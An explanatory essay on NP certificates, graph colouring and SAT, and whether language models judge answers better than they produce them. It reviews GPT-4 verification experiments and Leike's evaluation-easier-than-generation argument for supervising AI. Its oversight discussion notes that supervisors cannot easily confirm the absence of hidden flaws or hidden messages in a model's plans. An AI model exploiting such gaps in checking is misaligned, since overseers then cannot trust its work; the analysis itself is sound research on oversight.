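# Short certificates in complexity theory and what a trained language model finds easy to check

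## Certificates, the class NP and how a language model reads a problem

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input. One of its central distinctions is between finding a solution and checking one that is supplied. A Sudoku can take an evening to complete but only a minute or two to check. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and for thousands of these problems nobody has found a quick way to find a solution. Researchers and developers who work with language models (the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) often assume that a model, similarly, can judge an answer more easily than it can produce one. Whether it can depends on what "easily" means for a language model, so this section needs definitions from both fields.

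### Decision problems, P and NP

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an input of any size. Is this number prime? Does this road map have a round trip of under 500 kilometres? Each input is called an instance, and it is a yes-instance or a no-instance depending on the correct answer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed power $k$, it takes at most roughly $n^k$ steps on every input of length $n$. Doubling the input length multiplies this bound by $2^k$, whereas it squares a bound of $2^n$ steps. P is the class of decision problems for which some polynomial-time algorithm answers every instance correctly.

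The definition of NP goes through checking. A problem is in NP if there are a polynomial $p$ and a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, the checker, such that for every instance $x$:

$x$ is a yes-instance $\iff$ there is a string $y$, of length at most $p(|x|)$, for which $V$ accepts $(x, y)$.

The string $y$ is the certificate. The definition doesn't restrict how it is found, so it may come from a clever algorithm, a lucky guess or a very long search. The left-to-right direction of the double arrow is completeness, which means that if the instance has a solution, the checker accepts any valid certificate for it. The right-to-left direction is soundness, which means that if the instance has no solution, the checker rejects every string. Both are necessary, because a checker that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound, but neither can distinguish instances that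 have solutions from those that don't.

*The P versus NP Problem* (2022), the official problem statement for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, compares this definition with an older one from the computability theory of the 1930s. The older definition uses the same formula without NP's polynomial limits on certificate length and checking time, so $y$ can have any length and the checker can run for any finite time. It describes the problems whose yes-answers a computer can eventually confirm.

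Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore $y$ and solve the instance itself. Being in NP therefore doesn't mean that a problem is hard. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Mathematicians had known since the mid-1970s that this problem is in NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it is also in P.

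### A graph with five vertices

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and a set of edges, each of which joins two vertices. A 3-colouring gives every vertex one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes the map version in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), where the task is to colour the countries with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The decision problem is whether a graph has a 3-colouring, and the certificate is the colouring.

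Take the graph with vertices A, B, C, D and E and the six edges AB, AC, BC, BD, CD and DE. It consists of two triangles that share the side BC, with E joined only to D. The two proposed colourings below differ only at D.

| Edge | A red, B green, C blue, D red, E blue | A red, B green, C blue, D green, E blue |
|---|---|---|
| AB | red, green: fine | red, green: fine |
| AC | red, blue: fine | red, blue: fine |
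| BC | green, blue: fine | green, blue: fine |
| BD | green, red: fine | green, green: **clash** |
| CD | blue, red: fine | blue, green: fine |
| DE | red, blue: fine | green, blue: fine |
| Verdict | valid | invalid |

A program that does this check for any graph is very short:

```
def check(vertices, edges, colour):
    for v in vertices:
        if colour.get(v) not in {"red", "green", "blue"}:
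            return False
    for u, v in edges:
        if colour[u] == colour[v]:
            return False
    return True
```

The check covers each vertex once and each edge once. A blind search for a colouring would try the ways of giving one of three colours to each of five vertices, running the check on up to $3^5 = 243$ candidates until one passes. With 100 vertices, the check covers at most 4,950 edges, while the blind search has $3^{100}$ candidates, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

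You don't have to search all 243 colourings to find a valid one, though. A, B and C form a triangle, so they need three different colours, which allows 6 arrangements. D touches both B and C, so it must have the same colour as A. E can take either of the two colours not used for D. This gives $6 \times 1 \times 2 = 12$ valid colourings out of 243, and colouring the vertices in this order produces one of them in five steps with no backtracking.

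### SAT, and why the hard problems stand or fall together

The other standard example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, all of which have to hold. A clause is a few variables or their negations joined by OR, and in 3-SAT no clause has more than three of these items. The certificate is a truth assignment, and the checker confirms that each clause has at least one true item.

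Colouring translates into SAT without much trouble. Give each vertex three variables, such as A-red, A-green and A-blue. One clause per vertex requires at least one of its three to be true. For each edge and each colour, another clause forbids that colour at both ends: (not A-red) or (not B-red). The five-vertex graph becomes a formula with 15 variables and $5 + 18 = 23$ clauses, and the formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when the graph has a 3-colouring. (If an assignment makes two colours true at one vertex, either will do.)

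Both problems are NP-complete, which means that they are in NP and that every problem in NP can be translated into either one in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for either would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Fortnow puts the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands.

### What P ≠ NP would and would not give

Most complexity theorists think that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Fortnow is confident that they differ and does not expect to live to see a proof, by a person or a machine. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, put his confidence at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He had lowered it from 97% to 95% a few weeks earlier, then raised it slightly when Anthropic and OpenAI announced proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

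The fall of a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, had lowered it, and this changes how one should describe the gap between checking and solving. The hypothesis held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of variables. Popular accounts often state it as the claim that solving SAT takes exponential time. In late October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats every such bound, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* cautioned at the time that outside researchers had yet to verify the proofs, but both companies had also written theirs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. Fortnow, who had not gone through the argument himself, judged in Computational Complexity's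 *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that one could safely treat the hypothesis as dead.

The new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time. OpenAI's version takes about $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, and *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) points out that no polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT is known. 3-colouring gets the same kind of speed-up, because the translation above uses only three variables per vertex, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for it either. The speed-up does not extend to all of NP. Fortnow notes that problems such as the travelling salesman gain nothing, since translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

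A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no polynomial-time algorithm answers the 3-colouring question correctly on every graph. This is a claim about worst cases as graphs grow without limit, and it has no consequences for any single graph. For the five-vertex graph, a program that prints "yes" without reading its input is correct and as fast as a program can be. For any other single graph, however large, either that program or one that always prints "no" is correct. Similarly, a table of stored answers would cover every graph of up to 50 vertices in polynomial time, in the formal sense, although no computer could hold the table.

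The new 3-SAT algorithm overturns a 27-year-old hypothesis, but the improvement may make no difference at any size that anyone will ever run. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden by the $O$, the factor that multiplies $n$ in the exponent of the algorithm's bound is 1 at $2^{16}$ variables and still one half at $2^{256}$.

P ≠ NP would also leave open how common the hard instances are. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) treats how often hard problems are hard, if they exist, as a separate research question. Fortnow allows that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or that the classes might differ while solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

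### When there is no solution

Adding the edge AD to the five-vertex graph makes A, B, C and D all neighbours of one another, so they need four colours and no 3-colouring exists. A sound checker will reject all 243 candidate colourings. But how could somebody convince a checker that the answer is no?

In this case, the four vertices and their six edges are enough to show that the graph cannot be three-coloured. Some graphs cannot be three-coloured even though no four of their vertices are all neighbours of one another. One example is a ring of five vertices with a sixth connected to each of them. An odd ring needs all three colours, which leaves none for the sixth vertex. In other graphs the obstacle involves the whole graph, and nobody has found a form of evidence that is short for all of them. The record of a complete search would be a proof, but its length can grow exponentially with the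 size of the graph.

The class co-NP contains these reversed questions. "Does this graph have no 3-colouring?" is in co-NP because "does it have one?" is in NP. It is not known whether every problem in co-NP also has short certificates for its yes-answers, but most complexity theorists expect that some do not.

A record from route planning gives a feel for the difference. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. Anybody with the data could add up the distances. By June researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, and closing the remaining 69 took them until May 2004. The full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. The tour itself had not changed in those fourteen months. (It is also a case of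 a huge instance of an NP-complete problem that people did solve, which P ≠ NP in no way rules out.)

This asymmetry affects how easily a language model's answers can be checked. An answer that a graph has a 3-colouring can include the colouring, which a reader can then check. But a failed search, by that model or any other, is weak evidence that no 3-colouring exists, because the search may have missed one.

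### Tokens, forward passes and chains of thought

A language model receives a graph as a sequence of tokens rather than as a drawing or a table. Tokens are short pieces of text, such as a common word, part of a rare one, a digit or two, or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the prompt into these pieces and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The five-vertex graph and a proposed colouring might take up several dozen tokens. The three edges that connect D to its neighbours are then in three different places in the edge list, and D's colour is somewhere else in the prompt.

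The network processes this row in a forward pass, a single run through its fixed number of layers, to produce one token. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current models, every position in the row collects information from earlier positions and then transforms it. The last layer gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the software around the model picks one, often by a weighted random draw, so the same colouring can get different verdicts on different runs. A longer edge list gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but the number of layers is the same for six edges as for six thousand. The theory of circuits deals with what a fixed number of layers can compute.

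If a prompt requires "valid" or "invalid" as the next word, the model must do the whole check in a single forward pass. Otherwise it can first write a chain of thought, the intermediate tokens that come before its answer. Each new token joins the row and is available to every later pass. For the invalid colouring above, a model might list the six edges with their colours, note the clash at BD, and then give its verdict. The chain works like scratch paper, and it also adds computation, since each extra token brings another run through all the layers. Developers now train many models to write long chains, sometimes of many thousands of tokens, before they answer.

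### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

Anyone can confirm that the short program above accepts exactly the valid colourings by reading it, but nobody can confirm this for a language model by reading its billions of numerical weights. The model's reliability as a checker therefore has to be measured, which takes two numbers. The false rejection rate, which many papers call the false negative rate, is the share of valid solutions that the checker rejects. The false acceptance rate, often called the false positive rate, is the share of invalid solutions that it accepts.

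These rates correspond roughly to completeness and soundness. The match with soundness is loose, because soundness in the definition of NP only concerns instances that have no solution. If a checker accepts a wrong colouring of a colourable graph, it is still right that the graph is colourable, but an experimenter who wants to know whether the colouring is valid will count that as an error.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, hides most of this when most solutions are wrong. The table applies five imaginary checkers to all 243 colourings of the five-vertex graph, of which 12 are valid and 231 invalid.

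| Checker | Accuracy | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Share of accepted colourings that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all six edges | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Rejects everything | 95.1% | 100% | 0% | accepts none |
| Accepts everything | 4.9% | 0% | 100% | 4.9% |
| Overlooks the edge DE | 97.5% | 0% | 2.6% | 66.7% |
| Imagines an extra edge BE | 97.5% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

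Rejecting every colouring scores 95.1% and requires no ability. The last two rows have the same accuracy but opposite faults. The checker that overlooks DE accepts 6 invalid colourings along with the 12 valid ones, so a third of what it accepts is wrong despite its low false acceptance rate. The checker that adds a nonexistent edge between B and E never accepts an invalid colouring, but it rejects half of the valid ones. On a test set with equal numbers of valid and invalid colourings, their accuracies would be 98.7% and 75% respectively.

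The false acceptance rate also depends on which wrong solutions the test includes. Of the 231 invalid colourings, 78 have a clash on exactly one edge, like the one in the first table. The checker that overlooks DE accepts six invalid colourings, all of them among those 78. If the test included only those 78, the same checker's false acceptance rate would rise from 2.6% to 7.7%.

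## The argument from NP to language models, premise by premise

Developers rely in two ways on the idea that checking is easier than solving. In a self-critique loop, a model writes an answer, is prompted to look for faults in it, and revises it, repeating these steps until a stopping rule applies. In supervision, a person or a model judges work they could not have produced, and developers use the judgments to decide what to keep or as a training signal.

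In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) think that optimism about self-critique loops rests on "a rather classical argument from computational complexity". The advocates they quote make a more practical claim. Madaan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that when a model's first output falls short, the model "can often provide useful feedback" on it, and Weng and colleagues compared self-critique to the way people criticise their own work.

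In discussing supervision, Jan Leike appeals to P ≠ NP explicitly. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI when he published *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* in December 2022. One of his five reasons for optimism is that evaluation is easier than generation, and his first example is formal problems. He writes that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, and that if they are right, "there is a large class of problems for which this property is formally true". He adds that it also holds in practice for SAT solving, graph algorithms and proof search, at least for the algorithms people have thought of.

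P ≠ NP is only one item on Leike's list. The others are sports, consumer products, jobs and academic research. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet two committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5%, and agreement doesn't show that either committee was right. Leike grants that none of this implies that evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it, but he thinks it points strongly that way. He needs the principle for recursive reward modelling, in which people judge a model's output with help from other models, and their judgments are then used to train the model. If evaluation is easier, an assisted person keeps an advantage over an equally capable model that produces the work.

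So Leike argues from a range of examples, and his checker is an assisted person rather than a model that marks its own answers. An argument that goes all the way from NP to a trained model needs five premises:

1. Problems in NP have certificates that are cheap to check.
2. The tasks people give to language models resemble NP search problems, in which the job is to find a certificate.
3. The model's answer contains the certificate.
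4. A check that is cheap for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is easy for a trained model.
5. A model for which checking is easier than solving will judge answers better than it generates them.

The premise that an instance with a solution has a certificate that is quick to check is true by definition, if "quick" means polynomial time. The other four premises are open to dispute.

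### A sample selected for easy checking

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the step from NP to tasks in general. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so intuitions drawn from NP come from a selected sample. The post concludes that P ≠ NP supports a much weaker claim, that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy. Even this claim is too strong, because NP includes all of P, whose problems are also quick to solve.

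In the post's counterexample, generating an answer is easy but verifying one is impossible in general. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

Several commenters objected that this compares two different jobs, because the generator can pick any program while the checker has to handle every program it might receive. One gave the example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is easy to make a twelve-inch pile and very hard to judge one of 6.0000001 inches, but a customer who receives the second pile can ask for a taller one. A customer who wanted a program that halts can likewise send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

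Others pointed out that the checker in the example gets no certificate, only the program. According to the newsletter Computer Things, the certificate could be the number of steps after which the program halts. The checker runs the program for that many steps and sees whether it has halted. This doesn't put the halting problem in NP, because the number may be enormous. A 100-digit step count is short to write down, but no computer could run the program for that many steps.

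A commenter's example about semiprimes, the products of two primes, has the same structure. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is quick, but a reader who sees only 8,633 must look for factors to confirm that it is a semiprime. For numbers of many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer. But if the writer supplies the two factors, the reader can quickly multiply them and check that each is prime. Leike lists similar exceptions to his own principle. For example, hashing a picture of a dog (turning it into a short scrambled fingerprint) is easy, but telling whether a given fingerprint came from a picture of a dog is very difficult. Again, this difficulty disappears if the producer supplies the picture.

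A more general reply was that checking a decision problem can never be harder than solving it if the checker may use any valid form of proof, because the checker can ignore the certificate and run the solver. This is correct, but a supervisor usually wants to know whether a particular answer is right. A checker that solves the five-vertex graph itself establishes that a 3-colouring exists, without establishing whether the colouring it was given is one of the 12 valid ones.

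The post's author also gave a stronger example than halting: secure software. Writing some is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure, because security concerns every possible input and an adversary may have designed the software to fool the checker. A commenter answered that a correct claim of a security flaw is easy to confirm once someone points to the flaw. Both statements can be true because of the asymmetry between NP and co-NP. A flaw is a short certificate that the software is insecure, but there is no obvious short certificate that it is secure. An assistant can therefore report one flaw after another without its user ever knowing that none remain. Another commenter similarly observed that showing a plan contains no hidden message is more like a co-NP problem than an NP one.

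*A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) gives a formal example. A reduction translates one problem into another, such as colouring into SAT. Anyone can confirm that a program applied that translation correctly to one graph by going through the resulting formula once. But checking that a proposed reduction preserves the answer on every input of a given length adds a layer of logical quantification ("for every input") to whatever the two problems already involve.

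The thread discusses how often such cases matter. One commenter had looked at entries to a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour behind innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out, and the commenter asked for examples where they could not. The post's author replied that people would tend to overlook those examples, so their absence is weak evidence. The commenter answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so one can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. I found no such search in the thread.

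Another line of reply was that the intuition comes from everyday experience rather than from NP. People see that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. A defender of the post answered that reviewers find the work easy only because nobody expects them to catch every error. The response was that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how good a check has to be.

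Nothing about tasks in general follows from P ≠ NP, because the conjecture gives no information about which tasks have certificates. But people can choose or redesign tasks so that they have them. One commenter noted that most websites accept simple formatting codes from users instead of raw HTML, because it is hard to verify that raw HTML is harmless. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that what matters is whether the exceptions include the tasks people care about, and claimed that academic research is not an exception. In his later essay *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" despite a good part of a year's research on how to supervise them, and says he doesn't know why.

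### Answers that carry no certificate

A proposed 3-colouring of a graph is its own certificate, unlike a bare "yes, this graph has a 3-colouring". "Paris", as an answer to "What is the capital of France?", isn't its own certificate either, because no calculation on the word can confirm it, and the checker has to know the answer already or look it up.

Leike discusses a related case, in which a model has a reliable hunch that some number is prime and writes code that depends on it, but can offer no evidence. He proposes throwing the code out, much as the LessWrong commenter would send back the puzzling program. This protects the supervisor from unsupported claims but also rejects some correct work. It works only where the model could have supplied evidence that the supervisor can check.

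Models can nevertheless be better at judging facts than at recalling them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate this factual gap from the computational gap that people associate with P and NP. The factual gap resembles the difference between recognising a name on a list and remembering it unaided. A yes-or-no verdict requires a choice between two options, whereas an answer requires the right sequence of tokens from the whole vocabulary. They also describe an aesthetic gap, as when a reader recognises great prose without being able to write it. (Their statement that solving is "provably harder" than checking for many problems goes too far if it refers to NP, where the proof is still missing.)

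To study the factual gap, the researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each, with no questions in the training data. In all four model families, the models learned to recognise correct statements and reject false ones before they learned to produce the answers. At some stages, their accuracy at judging statements was well above chance while recall was close to zero. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, recall also collapsed faster than recognition.

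Checking has this advantage without any certificate, so the advantage can't be evidence that models inherit the asymmetry of NP. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the answer to each invented fact and trained the models on the new one. The models then produced the new answer, but when checking answers they accepted both the new one and the old one. A program that compared the answer with a current record would reject the old one.

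In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proposes a closer link between factual questions and NP. The paper sorts tasks by what the prompt leaves undetermined and compares each kind to a complexity class.

| Kind of task | What the prompt leaves open | Examples | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | Nothing | Arithmetic, formal proofs, fully specified code | P |
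| Ideally verifiable | Information that someone could supply | Factual questions, medical diagnosis | NP, with the missing information as the certificate |
| Unverifiable | Matters with no fixed answer | Creative writing, open-ended advice | No efficient checker |

Majumdar warns that this is not a formal equivalence, and that a fully verifiable task may still be intractable to compute. The two schemes can diverge, as they do on the question "Does this graph have a 3-colouring?" The graph contains all the information needed to answer it, which puts the question in the row for P, but the question is NP-complete. A colouring gives the checker no information that it could not have derived from the graph with unlimited computation, whereas an encyclopedia entry on France supplies new information that the checker has to trust.

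### The approximate-retrieval objection

When the answer contains a certificate, the model still has to check it. A program that checks a graph colouring follows the same instructions for every edge, but a trained network does this only if training has produced an equivalent procedure in its weights.

Stechly and colleagues go further and argue that the complexity of a task should be largely irrelevant to a language model's performance, especially if the model is doing something closer to approximate retrieval. Roughly, such a model produces text like what accompanied similar passages in its training data. It might recite the solution to a famous puzzle but fail to check a colouring of a small random graph. Its performance would depend on how familiar the case is, and not on the length of an algorithm it never runs.

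Their claim is conditional, and their experiments don't establish the condition. GPT-4 often rejected its own correct answers, which is consistent with approximate retrieval but also with a model that follows the right procedure and makes frequent mistakes. Complexity theory also doesn't apply to one of their three tasks, the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of the input, and here the input is always four numbers.

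The best reply is that models do retrieve, but what they retrieve can be a procedure. A model that writes a chain of thought doesn't need a stored verdict on the whole graph if it can retrieve the steps for checking one: find the colour of B, find the colour of D, compare them, and go on to the next edge. Each step is familiar even if the graph is new, and complexity theory counts the number of steps. Ruis and colleagues, cited by Davidson and colleagues, found that procedural reasoning in language models draws on a large, scattered set of training examples rather than a few identifiable sources, which fits this account. Retrieval is also a form of computation, so it can't take a network beyond the limits that complexity theory sets for networks of its kind.

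This reply shows that complexity is relevant, but it doesn't establish the premise. Limits on computation rule out some abilities, while the premise requires that a trained model be good at whatever takes little computation. The existence of a ten-line program for checking colourings doesn't guarantee that a model can check them well, because training may never have produced that procedure or may have produced an unreliable version.

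### Easier checking and better answers

Even if checking is easier than solving for some model, its verdicts may not improve its answers, because the same fault can affect both. Suppose the imaginary checker that overlooks the edge DE also overlooks it when solving the graph. As a solver, it avoids clashes on the other five edges, which leaves 18 colourings, of which 12 are valid. If it picks one of the 18 at random, it is right two-thirds of the time. Its 97.5% accuracy as a checker makes it seem much better at checking than at solving, but it accepts all 18 colourings it could produce, so a self-critique loop would leave its success rate at two-thirds.

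A second checker that overlooked AB instead would catch all six invalid colourings. This favours a separate checker, as in Leike's proposal, if its faults differ from the solver's. But a reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* worries that closely related models could make the same errors of judgment throughout a research project, with nobody independent to notice.

A checker that always gives the same verdict can still have high accuracy. To compare checking with solving fairly, Davidson and colleagues subtract the score of the best constant verdict, which is $\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ when a share $\alpha$ of the proposed answers is wrong.

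### Checking well and checking better than solving

The argument's conclusion can mean either that models check solutions well or that they check solutions better than they solve problems. Neither claim implies the other. A model that solves 2% of hard problems and gives the right verdict on 60% of a balanced set of proposed solutions may be better at checking than solving, but its verdicts are only slightly more reliable than chance. A model that solves 99% of easy problems and correctly judges 95% of proposed solutions checks well, but not as well as it solves.

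People who say "verification is easier than generation" may mean different things by it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has sometimes summarised his view this way. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, tries to locate his disagreement with Christiano. He guesses that Christiano's underlying intuition is the stronger claim that verification is generally easy.

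A supervisor who relies on a model's verdicts needs it to check well, however well it solves problems. A self-critique loop can work with a mediocre checker if its verdicts separate the model's own good answers from its bad ones. GPT-4's rejections of correct colourings are direct evidence that it does not check well. To know whether it checks better than it solves, we also need to know how often it can colour the same graphs.

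## How accurately models check colourings, assignments and plans

In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to colour 100 small graphs, and it coloured 16 correctly at its first attempt. They also gave it a correct colouring of each graph and asked whether the colouring was right. GPT-4 accepted 2 of the 100.

Stechly and Kambhampati then worked with Karthik Valmeekam on the longer paper that raised the approximate-retrieval objection. It covers the colouring experiment again and adds three other tasks. Both papers describe GPT-4 as it was in 2023, so their figures are out of date, but the papers are still worth reading closely because they give both error rates and many of the replies used to calculate them.

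### One hundred planar graphs

The researchers generated graphs at random, joining each pair of vertices with probability 0.4. They kept only planar graphs, which can be drawn without any edges crossing, and discarded any that matched an earlier graph with its vertices renamed. The 100 graphs they kept have 10 to 17 vertices and an average of 24 edges. For each graph, a program computed the smallest number of colours needed, which is never more than four for a planar graph. Because the graphs were new and random, GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them in training.

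Each graph then received five colourings:

- a correct one, from a randomised algorithm, with the smallest possible number of colours;
- the correct one with a single vertex recoloured to match one of its neighbours;
- the correct one with an extra colour in place of part of an existing one, which causes no clash but uses too many colours;
- a random one;
- one that GPT-4 had produced itself.

Eighteen of GPT-4's own colourings were valid, which brings the total to 118 valid colourings out of 500. A short Python program determined the correct verdicts by looping over the edges, much like the ten-line program in the first section. A colouring that used more colours than allowed counted as invalid.

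GPT-4 read each graph as a list of sentences such as "Vertex 0 is connected to vertex 7." The checking prompt gave the graph, the smallest number of colours needed and the proposed colouring. GPT-4 had to reply only "Verifier confirmed success." if the colouring was correct, and otherwise name the vertices of the same colour that shared an edge. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, so the software always took the most probable token and the replies were nearly repeatable.

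This wording gives the two verdicts unequal amounts of room. A model that obeys it has to commit itself to acceptance with its first token, after a single forward pass, whereas a rejection can run to several sentences. (GPT-4 did not always obey. In one published reply it goes through the vertices in turn and only then accepts.)

GPT-4 accepted 30 of the 500 colourings, and 5 of those 30 were valid. Two of the five were among the 100 correct colourings from the algorithm, so the other three must have been among the 18 valid ones that GPT-4 had written.

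### Invented edges and misremembered colours

Most of the reasons GPT-4 gave for its rejections were false. On the 100 correct colourings, 72 of its replies cited an edge that does not exist and 29 gave a vertex the wrong colour. Typically GPT-4 picked two vertices that did have the same colour and claimed that an edge joined them. It never invented a vertex. In a few replies, it reversed the rule and objected that two vertices of the same colour were *not* connected.

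In one published log, GPT-4 repeatedly tries to colour a graph with 14 vertices and 17 edges. GPT-4's second colouring has one clash, where an edge joins vertices 3 and 11, which have the same colour. When GPT-4 checks this colouring, it misses that clash and reports three others, between 2 and 3, 7 and 11, and 9 and 13. The vertices in each of these pairs do share a colour, but no edge joins them. In the next round, GPT-4 finds both real clashes but also reports two false ones. In one of these, it says that vertices 0 and 11 both have colour 2, although vertex 0 has colour 1.

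The imaginary checker that adds an edge between B and E to the five-vertex graph makes the same mistake on a much smaller scale. A valid colouring of a 14-vertex graph has dozens of pairs of vertices with the same colour, and inventing an edge between any one of those pairs is enough to make a checker reject the colouring (a later section turns this into a probability model). Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanation was accurate in only about a quarter of all cases, and only when it named no more than one edge.

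### Both error rates on four tasks

In the later paper, Stechly and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 on colouring and three more tasks. For the Game of 24, the arithmetic puzzle from the previous section, they assembled 4,100 expressions. They included four for each of 1,000 puzzles: one correct expression, one with a wrong operation, one with a wrong number and one random expression. GPT-4 had written the remaining 100. They computed the true values with a symbolic mathematics library.

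The other two tasks involve planning. In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks on a table, and the solver must find a sequence of actions that turns one arrangement into another. Each action has preconditions. For instance, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing lies on the block. Checking a plan means going through its actions in order, confirming that the preconditions hold, updating the positions and comparing the final arrangement with the goal. A program called VAL does this and supplied the true verdicts. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules but states them in misleading words. For example, the action "succumb" requires "pain" to be true of an object.

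A plan certifies that the goal is reachable, but finding some plan for Blocksworld is computationally easy, because a program can put every block on the table and rebuild the stacks from there. P ≠ NP therefore gives no reason to expect a large gap between solving and checking on this task.

In the table, "step by step" marks a second set of runs in which GPT-4 was prompted to reason before giving its verdict. The score for rejecting everything and the last column are calculated from the paper's counts.

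| Task | Score for rejecting everything | Accuracy | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Share of accepted solutions that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 74.9% | 87.0% | 20.7% | 10.4% | 71.8% |
| Game of 24, step by step | 74.9% | 98.8% | 4.3% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| Graph colouring | 76.4% | 72.4% | 95.8% | 6.5% | 16.7% |
| Graph colouring, step by step | 76.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 10.7% | 53.4% |
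| Blocksworld | 69.0% | 71.8% | 15.5% | 18.6% | 67.2% |
| Blocksworld, step by step | 69.0% | 77.6% | 23.9% | 7.5% | 81.9% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 79.4% | 79.6% | 97.1% | 0.5% | 60.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, step by step | 79.4% | 81.8% | 72.8% | 3.3% | 68.3% |

GPT-4 judged 362 of 500 colourings correctly (72.4%), but a checker that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%. It accepted 4.2% of the valid colourings and 6.5% of the invalid ones. Five of the 30 colourings it accepted were valid, compared with about seven expected in a random sample of 30. Its verdicts therefore gave no visible information about which colourings were valid.

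GPT-4's verdicts were quite informative on the Game of 24 and Blocksworld. It accepted 79% of the correct Game of 24 expressions and 10% of the wrong ones, and 85% of the valid Blocksworld plans and 19% of the invalid ones. The Blocksworld accuracies in the table understate this and don't match the paper's error counts, which give 82.4% for the first prompt and 87.4% for the step-by-step prompt.

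The Game of 24 data also show that a model can have a low false acceptance rate even when its checks go wrong about half the time. GPT-4 had to state the value of each expression as well as its verdict. For expressions with a wrong operation, it computed the right value 47.5% of the time but gave the right verdict 92.1% of the time. Almost any arithmetic mistake gives a number other than 24, so the model still correctly rejects the expression. On a correct expression, the same mistake leads to a false rejection.

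The comparison between the two versions of Blocksworld is the best evidence in either paper for the approximate-retrieval objection. VAL would go through the same kind of steps on both, and the two checks have the same computational complexity. Yet GPT-4's false rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 97.1% when the vocabulary changed. The length of the check can't explain this, so the familiarity of the words must matter a great deal. But GPT-4 didn't depend entirely on familiar words, because when allowed to reason it accepted 27% of the valid Mystery plans and only 3% of the invalid ones.

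### Room to reason

Asking GPT-4 to reason before giving a verdict helped most on the Game of 24, where accuracy rose to 98.8%. GPT-4 wrote 17 times as many tokens, and the cost of a check more than doubled. On colouring, accuracy rose only to 77.6%, barely above the score for rejecting everything. But GPT-4's verdicts had become informative, since it now accepted 40% of the valid colourings and 11% of the invalid ones.

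Stechly and colleagues observe that colourings and plans, like the Game of 24, need only a simple, linear check, so a chain of thought should in theory help equally well with all three. One possible reason it does not is the number of steps. An expression in the Game of 24 contains three operations, while a graph in their colouring set has 24 edges on average, and for each edge GPT-4 must find two colours in a list. The paper reports no runs on smaller or larger graphs that would distinguish this explanation from others.

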